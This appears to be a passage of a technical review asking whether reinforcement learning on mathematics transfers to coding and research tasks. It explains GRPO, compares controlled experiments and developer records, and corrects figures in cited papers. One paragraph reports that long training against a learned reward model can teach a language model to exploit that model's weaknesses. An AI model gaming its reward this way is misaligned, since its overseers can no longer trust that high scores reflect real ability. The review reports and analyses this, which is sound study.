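# Does reinforcement learning on mathematics transfer to coding and research tasks?

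## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and the tasks it might help

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several answers to a problem, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. Math RL is RLVR on math problems only, usually with a reward for the correct final answer. RLVR spread after OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024 and, in January 2025, DeepSeek published how it trained DeepSeek-R1.

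Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because answers can be checked quickly. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia report that their checkers took about 3.9 seconds for 1,024 math answers and about 552 seconds for 1,024 programs. Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if people had to do the grading, the model would get only as many attempts as they had time to grade. Most research has no quick, automatic check, since no program can determine, for example, whether a hypothesis deserves a year's work.

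Toner asks where else developers can grade answers automatically, and how much gains in the graded areas carry over to other tasks. She takes a middle position, guessing that developers will find a few more gradable areas and that the gains will carry over enough for small hand-made datasets to suffice for many other tasks.

Forecasts of automated research depend heavily on that spillover. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) wrote that he now expects machines to do AI research from end to end. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views split into two camps. One expected each automated task to speed up the automation of the next. The other expected a plateau, and one argument for it was that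 the tasks AI systems handle so far may be unusually easy to specify and grade.

Redwood Research's 2026 forecast, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, puts slightly less than 30% on full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028. That is almost double the author's earlier estimate, partly because models had finished months' worth of software work in projects where tests were easy to run. But the author thinks models' judgment improves much more slowly and does not transfer well between domains. If that is right, more math RL will do little for the part of research that depends on judgment.

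### How the training works

The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One training step runs as follows.

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 16 answers to each of 32 problems per step.
2. A verifier, here a program that compares each answer with a reference answer, gives it a reward r of 1 or 0.
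3. The algorithm converts the rewards into "advantages", which measure how much better or worse each answer did than its group: A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. It changes the model's weights so that every token (word or word fragment) in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the model learns only from the contrast between its own better and worse attempts. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly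 when it is rarer.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update from one problem equals σ(s₊ − s₋). Here s₊ and s₋ are the average directions in which the weights would have to move to make the correct and the wrong answers more likely, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k)) / G when k of the G answers are correct. σ is largest when half the answers are right. It is zero when all are right or all are wrong, so the model learns nothing from that problem. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight will contain no correct answer. Math RL therefore depends on problems that the model already solves sometimes,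 which is one reason researchers dispute whether it adds abilities or only brings out existing ones.

Studies implement GRPO differently, which can affect comparisons between their results. Dividing by σ gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Standard GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, but Chen and colleagues turned that penalty off.

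### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends only on the final answer. Chen and colleagues' verifier checks whether the model's final boxed expression is algebraically equivalent to the reference. Since all tokens in a response share one advantage, every line of a faulty argument is rewarded if it happens to reach the right number, while a slip in the last step means that an otherwise sound argument is penalized throughout. The training problems also have to suit the verifier, so Chen and colleagues excluded proofs, multiple-choice questions, and questions with long or complex answers, leaving only part of mathematics for training.

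The case for transfer starts with the fact that nobody specifies how the model should reason, so training strengthens whatever habits produce more correct answers. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no imitation stage beforehand. During training, the model's responses grew longer and came to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches, while its accuracy on the American math competition AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Toner argues that tactics such as noticing a mistake and backtracking, or splitting a problem into parts, should help almost anywhere. R1-Zero can't show whether training on math alone transfers to coding, because DeepSeek also trained it on coding and logic problems, which partly explains its good results in coding contests.

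Two other training methods often come up as comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written solutions, often ones that a stronger model produced. It raises the probability of every token in the solution, regardless of what the model would have written itself, and it shows the model no failures. The second method trains a model against a reward model, a separate neural network that learns from preferences between pairs of responses and then scores a whole response without a reference answer. People traditionally supply the preferences, though for DeepSeek-R1 another language model supplied them for 66,000 pairs. A reward model can score an essay or a piece of advice, which a math verifier cannot, but it is also easier to exploit. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that long training against a reward model may teach the language model to take advantage of the reward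 model's weaknesses, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

### The target tasks, from near to far

Competitive programming is the task most similar to mathematics. The problems are short and self-contained, and hidden tests check whether a program produces the right outputs within the time limit. The tests miss any error they do not trigger. Chen and colleagues found wrong programs that passed every test in one public training set. When they included such weakly tested problems in their own training, accuracy on the evaluation problems fell suddenly partway through. When faulty tests rejected correct programs, training stalled early.

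In a software engineering task, an agent (a model that acts through tools) changes a real code repository or computer environment over many steps. Tests can show that the new feature works and the old ones still do, but not whether the next programmer will be able to read the code. A Redwood Research author had agents complete what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on two large projects, and judged the code quality low. Running the tests also takes long enough to slow training. DeepSeek gave this as the reason it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where R1 improved only modestly on its predecessor.

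Question answering in law or medicine is further from mathematics in content, because it relies on knowledge that cannot be derived. Its answers can still be easier to check than a repository change, since on a multiple-choice exam the verifier only compares one letter. That comparison does not measure the quality of the analysis behind the letter, or whether a real client would have needed a different question answered. A task with a definite answer can also be hard to check. Toner's example is a proposed chemical synthesis, which either works or does not, but has to be tested in a laboratory.

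Open-ended writing and analysis have no reference answer to compare with. A program can count words or look for required terms, but judging anything more takes people, a reward model or another language model. Toner warns that nothing guarantees that a model's judgment reflects what an expert would value. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) concludes from its experiments that verifiers do not reward the qualities that open-ended evaluations measure.

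Research comes last on the list, although parts of it belong near the start. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels, from engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and ideation, to strategy and leadership at the top. Benchmarks exist for the two lower levels, where a checker can test whether the code runs and whether a measured number improved. In January 2026 the workshop's organizers knew of none for the two upper levels. Those levels require research judgment, the ability to tell which questions, plans and results are worth pursuing, and it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good one.

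Which tasks a program can check also changes as models improve. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a program would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked impossible to verify.

### Measuring a gain

Transfer is a gain on kinds of tasks that the training did not include, and forgetting is a loss that the training causes on tasks outside its domain. Both are measured relative to the base model, meaning the model before the training under study. *DeepSeekMath* reports a case of forgetting from ordinary next-token training, not RL. A small model trained first on code solved 40.0% of the short Python problems in the MBPP benchmark, but 17.0% after further training on math text. When the developers mixed the code and math in a single training stage,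 the score was 39.4%.

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Because results vary between attempts, careful researchers average over many of them. Chen and colleagues report that on AIME 2024 the standard error is 1.8 percentage points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.7 with 64, so a two-point gain measured with only a few attempts per problem is weak evidence of improvement.

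Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time adds little to pass@1, but the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Training that makes the model solve such problems reliably therefore raises pass@1 a great deal but barely changes pass@64. If a study reports only pass@1, readers cannot tell whether training had this effect or enabled the model to solve new problems.

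### Gains that are not transfer

A model may score higher on code after math RL for reasons other than transfer, and researchers have to rule out three of them before they can claim transfer.

Math RL can improve scores on other tasks by fixing how a model formats its answers. A base model may work out the right answer and still score zero because it didn't put the answer in the required place. Math RL teaches it to finish its reasoning and mark its answer clearly, which also helps when a grader extracts a program from a code block. Researchers can test for this effect by grading the base model's answers more leniently, or by training a comparison model on format alone. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trains models on math using signals from format and length instead of correct answers.

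Longer responses are harder to rule out as an explanation for gains in programming, since a model that has only learned to write more about everything could do better there too. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit on response length from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the average response of their smaller model grew from 4,000 to around 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 55% to 62%. Some of the lengthening may come from GRPO, which has a bias that can favor longer responses (*OR Else*, 2026). The natural control is to give the base and trained models the same token budget and check that the base model has room to use it. Even then, the effect of length is hard to separate from transfer, because the model may use the extra tokens to check its work, a habit that might itself transfer.

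The third is overlap with training data. The test problems may have appeared in the math set or in the web text of the model's original training. Chen and colleagues removed training problems that shared nine-word sequences with common math benchmarks, and they tested on LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems. Filters that match word sequences miss paraphrases. The subject matter can also overlap. Programming contests include many counting and number theory problems, so a general gain should also appear on string handling and graph problems.

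The more realistic forms of evidence tend to be less controlled. Experiments that train a model on math alone and test it on other tasks isolate the cause best, but they mostly use small models. Developers' records of successive training stages describe stronger models, but several things often change between stages. Studies that span many domains, or vary the reward along with the problems, help to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of how answers are checked. Training experiments with software agents are closer to real work, but their tools and long sequences of actions make comparisons harder. Theory can explain why a gain should transfer or fade, but it needs to be tested by these experiments. Frontier models allow the most realistic tests of research ability but the least control, because their developers publish too little about training for outsiders to trace a gain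 to mathematics.

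## Controlled experiments that train on mathematics alone

Training a second copy of the model on the same math problems with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also show how much the results depend on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated it with the same math data in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and added a model from another family.

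In both studies, math RL harmed the models' other abilities much less than SFT did, and it raised the LiveCodeBench score of the model used in both by 6 to 11 percentage points. The studies agree less on the other tasks. The first study's headline figure for transfer to other reasoning tasks depends mostly on one planning benchmark, on which the base model scored worse than random guessing.

### An audit of released models

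Huan and colleagues first tested over 20 open-weight reasoning models, most of which other groups had trained, and compared them with their starting models. They used twelve benchmarks in three groups:

- **Math:** AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.
- **Other reasoning:** LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists).
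- **Non-reasoning:** IFEval (obeying explicit instructions, such as a required format), CoQA (questions about a passage), HaluEval (spotting false answers) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

On the non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models in the main comparison did worse on average than their starting models, while five of the six RL models did better. These results support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that most models that succeed in math fail to transfer their gains, but eight of the nine SFT models improved on the other reasoning tasks. Some of them, such as the OpenThinker models, had also been trained on solutions to programming problems.

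The audit can't isolate the effect of RL, because the SFT and RL models had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, whose scores were high enough to fall substantially. All six RL models began as base models, and most of those scored too low to fall much. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 64.6% on HaluEval before SFT, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.9% before RL. Consistent with this, the only RL model that got worse, DAPO-Qwen-32B, began from the base model with the highest instruction-following score. After math RL, its score fell from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval.

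DAPO-Qwen-32B also made the largest coding gain of the RL models, from 28.6% to 52.6% on LiveCodeBench. SimpleRL-14B gained nearly as much, from 15.3% to 37.9%, although its average math score rose by only about 7 points. Its coding gain was three times its math gain probably because the base model often failed to submit a program that the grader could run and RL fixed this, not because math training taught it that much programming.

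### One model trained in two ways

The controlled experiment started both RL and SFT from Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model without instruction tuning, and used about 47,000 math problems. For RL, Huan and colleagues ran GRPO for 140 steps with 16 attempts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. For SFT, they generated solutions to the same problems with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, kept those with correct answers, and trained on them for one and a half passes through the data. They made two SFT versions, one from solutions written in Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, which shows long reasoning, and one from solutions written in its ordinary mode.

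| Benchmark (scores in %) | Base | Math RL | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
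| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

RL raised all twelve scores. SFT with thinking did nearly as well on AIME and MATH500, but it cut the model's LiveCodeBench score by about a quarter and its IFEval score by well over a third. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference in coding when they trained on 232,000 questions that also covered subjects such as chemistry and business. LiveCodeBench was 32.9% after RL and 19.7% after SFT. Training on a single subject therefore does not fully explain the loss in coding after SFT.

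One of the test prompts helps explain the collapse on the non-reasoning tasks. It asks for a resignation email and tells the model to repeat the request word for word first, with nothing before it. The RL model complied. The SFT model began by writing out its reasoning, which already broke the instruction, and then spent over 3,000 tokens repeatedly reconsidering what the instruction meant. It had learned from its teacher to deliberate before every answer, even when the task forbids it.

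Two of the averages reported with these results don't match the scores in their rows. The paper gives the RL model an average of 60.0 on the other reasoning tasks, but its four scores average 51.0. For SFT without thinking, the paper gives 45.2, but the scores average 44.1. The first error matters more because it increases the RL model's lead over SFT with thinking from 5.7 points to 14.7.

### Working out the Transferability Index

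To compare models with different starting points, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each benchmark, the relative gain is the change in score divided by the base score:

relative gain = (trained score − base score) / base score

The index for a group of tasks is the group's mean relative gain as a percentage of the mean relative gain in math:

TI = 100 × (mean relative gain on the group) / (mean relative gain on math)

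An index of 100 means that scores on the other tasks rose by the same percentage as math scores. A negative index means that scores on the other tasks fell.

The RL model's relative gains in math average 1.76 (3.28 and 3.09 on the two AIME exams, 0.45 on MATH500 and 0.21 on OlympiadBench). Its relative gains on the other reasoning tasks average 1.48 (0.35 on GPQA-Diamond, 0.37 on LiveCodeBench, 5.11 on ACPBench and 0.07 on HeadQA). These gains give an index of 83.9, but the paper reports 79.6.

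The correction is larger for SFT with thinking. Its scores give an index of 85.7, but the paper prints 68.6, which is also the model's ACPBench score and may be a copying error. With both figures corrected, SFT has a slightly higher index than RL on the other reasoning tasks, although its scores fell on two of the four.

ACPBench causes this odd result. It accounts for 87% of the RL model's summed relative gains on the other reasoning tasks, because each gain is divided by the base score, which is only 10.7 on ACPBench. Without ACPBench, the index is 15.0 for RL and −0.5 for SFT with thinking, so RL is clearly ahead again, though its index is much smaller. The base score is also suspect. Huan and colleagues used only ACPBench's multiple-choice questions, which have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 10.7% suggests that the base model often failed to give an answer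 the grader could recognize. Both SFT versions also jumped to nearly 70% on this benchmark, so the jump has little to do with RL.

The non-reasoning index has a similar weakness. The RL model's figure of 29.3 is correct, but CoQA accounts for 88% of the summed gains, and without it the index is 4.6. The index also divides by the math gain, so SFT without thinking, which barely improved at math, has an index of 741.5 on the other reasoning tasks, by far the highest of the three. For two of the small RL models in the audit, the base model scored zero on AIME, so the formula would divide by zero. Raw scores are a better guide than the index wherever a base score is close to zero.

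### How far each method moves the model

Huan and colleagues suggest that SFT does more damage than RL because it changes the model more. In the first of two tests, they ran the same questions through the model before and after training and recorded the activations at each layer. They reduced these to two dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), averaged over the layers and measured how far the center had moved. After RL, it had moved 8.5 units on math questions, 3.5 on other reasoning and 36.9 on non-reasoning tasks, compared with 19.2, 6.7 and 38.2 after SFT with thinking.

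The last pair of numbers fits the explanation poorly. On non-reasoning tasks, the two models' representations moved almost equally far, yet RL raised the average score from 45.7 to 53.2 while SFT cut it to 21.1. The distance between two centers evidently doesn't capture what caused this difference in scores.

The second test measured how much training changed the models' word choices. The researchers used KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare each trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's. On IFEval prompts it was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for SFT without thinking, and on MATH500 it was 0.084 and 0.372. The researchers also checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token that the trained models chose. The average shift was about 1 rank after RL and 10.6 after SFT without thinking. On one word problem,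 15 tokens in the RL model's answer had changed rank, including "Now", "define" and "add", compared with 390 in the SFT model's answer, many of them "Wait" or "Alternatively". The SFT model's answer was also far longer, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference.

The token measurements match the scores more closely than the PCA distances do. This evidence is still correlational, because the experiment did not vary the method while holding the drift constant.

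### The same data with a second model

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 problems from the same math collection. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that was already instruction-tuned. Their RL runs lasted 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. For SFT, they trained both models on the same 40,000 demonstrations generated by Qwen3-32B.

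| Benchmark (scores in %) | Qwen base | Qwen math RL | Qwen SFT | Gemma start | Gemma math RL | Gemma SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 25.2 | 48.7 | 17.4 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| OMEGA (math) | 11.4 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
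| CodeContests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| DELTA (coding) | 11.4 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| HeadQA | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
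| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 3.9 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

Math RL raised Qwen's scores on 8 of 14 benchmarks outside math and lowered them on 6. It raised Gemma's scores on 4 and lowered them on 10. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that success in the training domain doesn't reliably predict results elsewhere. They attribute the differences to the solution strategies that training favors in each model.

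Gemma learned little math, which is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Its average over the four math benchmarks rose by about 2 points, against 12 for Qwen, and its OMEGA score fell slightly. This left little to carry over to programming, so Gemma's flat LiveCodeBench score is weak evidence against transfer, though its losses do count as forgetting.

Some of the changes may be noise. Every ToolUse score in the table is a multiple of 1/97, which suggests the test has 97 questions. If so, Qwen answered eight fewer questions correctly after training, and Gemma answered nine more. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is 6 to 7 percentage points if the errors are independent, so either change could be due to chance. The evidence for a change on CodeContests is stronger. In a separate run with 1,024 attempts at each of its 377 problems, the average success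 rate rose from 19.7% to 25.8% for Qwen and fell from 23.3% to 21.2% for Gemma.

The researchers also examined individual failures. On a ToolUse question that requests five facts about axolotls, the base model makes a single correct tool call. The RL model makes the same call, then writes a request for the tool's output, simulates the rest of the exchange and repeats the call, and the grader marks it wrong. On a HaluEval question about which of two magazines appeared first, the RL model accepts a false answer that the base model had rejected. The first error looks like a change in how the model usually responds, which better formatting might fix, while the second is a mistake of judgment in a correctly formatted reply.

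HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so even a model that guessed would score well above zero. The SFT models' scores of 0.0% therefore mean that they did not produce answers the grader would accept. The evaluation also cut off Science and ToolUse responses at 4,096 tokens, which penalizes models that reason at length before answering. On HeadQA and MC-TACO, the graders compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each option, so the model did not have to write an answer. SFT did far less harm on those two benchmarks, and Qwen's MC-TACO score rose. Much of the apparent forgetting on these benchmarks may therefore be a failure to stop reasoning and answer. Users would still see a failure, but it may be easier to repair than lost knowledge.

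Cheng and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on the math set plus 5,000 coding problems. This mixed run reached 36.7% on LiveCodeBench, and math alone had achieved about four-fifths of that improvement. On CodeContests, the mixed run reached 30.2%, and math alone had achieved less than a third of the improvement. The CodeContests test problems and the added training problems came from the same collection, Eurus-2-RL, which may have favored the mixed run. Still, the comparison suggests that a small amount of training on coding problems can improve coding more than a large amount of training on math.

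### Comparing the two studies

The studies share eleven benchmarks and a base model. The table below shows the change in score from that base model, in percentage points. For Huan and colleagues' SFT model, the table uses the version with thinking.

| Benchmark | RL, Huan and colleagues | RL, Cheng and colleagues | SFT, Huan and colleagues | SFT, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +42.7 | +18.8 | +39.0 | +48.7 |
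| AIME 2025 | +28.7 | +11.2 | +27.7 | +34.7 |
| MATH500 | +27.4 | +11.9 | +24.6 | +12.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | +10.9 | +5.9 | −7.8 | −10.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +15.1 | +4.9 | +13.3 | +13.7 |
| ACPBench | +54.7 | +11.8 | +57.9 | +7.5 |
| HeadQA | +2.6 | +0.9 | −2.8 | +0.3 |
| CoQA | +18.2 | +41.8 | −8.3 | −10.2 |
| IFEval | +0.8 | −6.6 | −26.9 | −44.2 |
| HaluEval | +5.0 | −6.7 | −33.4 | −35.8 |
| MC-TACO | +6.3 | +13.5 | −29.5 | +16.7 |

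In both studies, LiveCodeBench scores rise under RL and fall under SFT, and RL does less overall damage than SFT. In Cheng and colleagues' full table, RL beats SFT on 12 of the 14 non-math benchmarks for Qwen and on all 14 for Gemma. One of Qwen's two exceptions is GPQA-Diamond, where SFT reached 56.1% and RL 47.3%.

Huan and colleagues' finding that RL leaves general abilities intact did not replicate in Cheng and colleagues' study. After RL, the same base model lost 6.6 points on IFEval, 6.7 on HaluEval and about 8 on each of two safety benchmarks that include harmful requests. RL's advantage at math did not replicate either, since the SFT model scored almost twice as high as the RL model on both AIME exams.

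The disagreement over ACPBench comes from the base model's score, which Huan and colleagues measured at 10.7% and Cheng and colleagues measured at 54.3%, using the same weights. The two teams' base scores on LiveCodeBench, GPQA-Diamond and HaluEval were nearly the same, so they probably prompted or graded ACPBench differently. Cheng and colleagues used each model's own chat template and allowed up to 32,768 tokens for an answer. After RL, the ACPBench scores were also nearly the same, at 65.4% for Huan and colleagues and 66.1% for Cheng and colleagues. Most of the 54.7-point gain that Huan and colleagues reported was therefore due to a base score that was too low.

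Replacing 10.7 with 54.3 in the first study's index lowers the RL model's figure from 83.9 to 14.1. Mixing scores from two test setups is crude, but the second study's own scores give a similar index of 19.8 on the same four reasoning tasks, with its own math benchmarks as the divisor. These two figures and the 15.0 from leaving ACPBench out suggest that the relative gain on other reasoning tasks was between a seventh and a fifth of the gain in math.

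The gap in the math gains is harder to explain. The base models scored about the same on AIME 2024, and both teams used GRPO with the same learning rate, batch size, number of attempts and limit on response length. Cheng and colleagues trained for longer, yet their RL model reached 33.1%, against 55.7% in the first study. That difference is far too large to come from random variation in the sampled test answers. Adding 5,000 coding problems raised their result to 46.2%, so modest changes to a run can change the score a lot. Each team reports only one training run per condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance variation between runs.

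The second study's smaller gain in coding may be due to its smaller gain in math. Scores on the three shared math benchmarks rose by an average of 33 points in the first study and 14 in the second. For each point gained in math, LiveCodeBench scores rose by 0.33 points in the first study and 0.42 in the second, so the rate of transfer was similar. Cheng and colleagues' fitted training curves also show coding improving more slowly than math. Over the first 200 steps, each doubling of training was associated with a gain of about 5.4 points on AIME 2024 and 1.1 on LiveCodeBench.

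Neither team trained a comparison model on format alone, so some of the coding gain may come from cleaner or more complete submissions. The base scores on LiveCodeBench were nearly identical in the two test setups, which is mildly reassuring because a fragile format would probably have produced different scores, as it did on ACPBench. Math RL seems to give this Qwen model a real but modest improvement in competitive programming, but the evidence from Gemma is too weak to show whether other model families would benefit.

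### Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

The reward may matter less than RL being on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own attempts. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* now identifies on-policy training as the key mechanism, whether the learning signal comes from rewards or supervised examples. Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After SFT, Gemma, which imitated a teacher from another model family, got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside math, whereas Qwen, with a teacher from its own family, got worse on 10.

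The amount of data differed too. Cheng and colleagues' RL runs generated about 1.6 million responses, while SFT processed about 60,000. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this imbalance explains SFT's poor transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math by RL with 8 attempts per problem, then built SFT sets of increasing size for the same problems. With one correct solution per problem, SFT matched RL in math but fell short on twelve general reasoning tasks. With as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL. It did about as well as RL when they added 98,000 incorrect attempts to match RL's total. SFT did better than RL on a set of the same size with 90% of the solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger one.

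Hou and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that RL generalizes while SFT memorizes. The result does weaken the case for RL itself, but their best recipe still needs an RL-trained model to imitate. The result also fits the on-policy explanation, since the RL model's solutions resemble what the base model would have written itself. The general tasks they describe cover science, planning and language, so the result doesn't show whether better SFT data would also prevent the loss in programming.

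These measurements have the same problem with base scores as the first study's. RL raised the average on the twelve general tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and three benchmarks accounted for about four-fifths of that gain. One of them, MMLU-Pro, rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Its questions have up to ten options, so the base model had done no better than guessing. After SFT on the stronger model's solutions, the score was 1.1%, which again suggests that the model gave responses the grader couldn't parse.

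SFT's losses may also come from stopping training too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance outside the training domain first falls during SFT on long reasoning, then recovers and improves if training continues. Both Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes through their demonstrations, possibly before performance could recover. Their experiments support choosing RL over short SFT on another model's solutions, but longer or better-matched SFT could narrow the difference.

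## Developers' stage-by-stage records: from mathematics to competitive programming

Some developers train a model on one domain at a time and run the same benchmarks after each stage. If the coding score rises during a stage that contains only math problems, the math training probably caused the rise, because the model had no other training between the two tests. These records cover longer training and stronger starting models than the controlled experiments. But developers order the stages to produce a good model rather than to isolate causes, and they seldom train a second copy that skips the math stage. They also choose which benchmarks to report and which saved version of the model to carry into the next stage.

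Four Nvidia reports, with overlapping teams and much shared training data, contain detailed stage-by-stage records. In the first, math RL raised competitive programming scores by 3 to 7 percentage points. The gain shrank as the starting models improved, and the most recent model had no separate math RL stage.

### Math first, then code

Chen and colleagues started with two models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on R1's written solutions. They trained both on about 49,000 math problems and then on 8,520 programming problems. Before this training, both models scored above 80% on EvalPlus, an easier coding benchmark, so they could already submit a program properly. Better formatting is therefore less likely to explain their gains than those of an untuned base model.

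| Benchmark (scores in %) | 7B start | 7B after math RL | 7B after code RL | 14B start | 14B after math RL | 14B after code RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 66.9 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 50.2 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 58.6 | 61.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1 | 37.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 50.9 | 54.9 |

Math RL produced 6.8 points of the smaller model's 14.2-point gain on LiveCodeBench v5 and 5.5 points of the larger model's 8-point gain. On the v6 problems, which date from February to April 2025 and are less likely to have leaked into earlier training data, it added only 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.0 for the larger. With about 175 problems in v6, that is five or six more solved, so the difference between the v5 and v6 gains may be chance. Code RL then added between 2.5 and 7.4 points in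 coding and changed AIME scores by at most one point.

Chen and colleagues originally put math before code to save time. Programs took about 140 times as long to check as math answers, so in a mixed batch the programs would have held up the math answers. The researchers noticed the benefit to coding afterwards. They also found that code RL reached a higher final accuracy on LiveCodeBench when it started from the math-trained model than from the original one. This comparison is the closest in the four reports to a test without the math stage. However, the math-trained model had also been through well over a thousand extra steps of RL, and the researchers don't report a longer code run to match, so more training on code might have helped just as much.

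Chen and colleagues contrast their results with OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which had SFT on math only and scored 19.3% on LiveCodeBench v5. They don't give its starting point or its coding score before SFT, so the comparison can't show whether SFT harmed its coding, or by how much. Huan and colleagues put one base model through both kinds of training, which gives much better evidence on that question. Chen and colleagues' table also mislabels the AIME scores of the finished models, which had trained on code too, as results of "math-only RL". This overstates the math stage's effect on AIME 2025 by about 1 point for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. The table also gives the larger model's coding score after math RL as 58.9, not 58.6.

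### Stronger starting models

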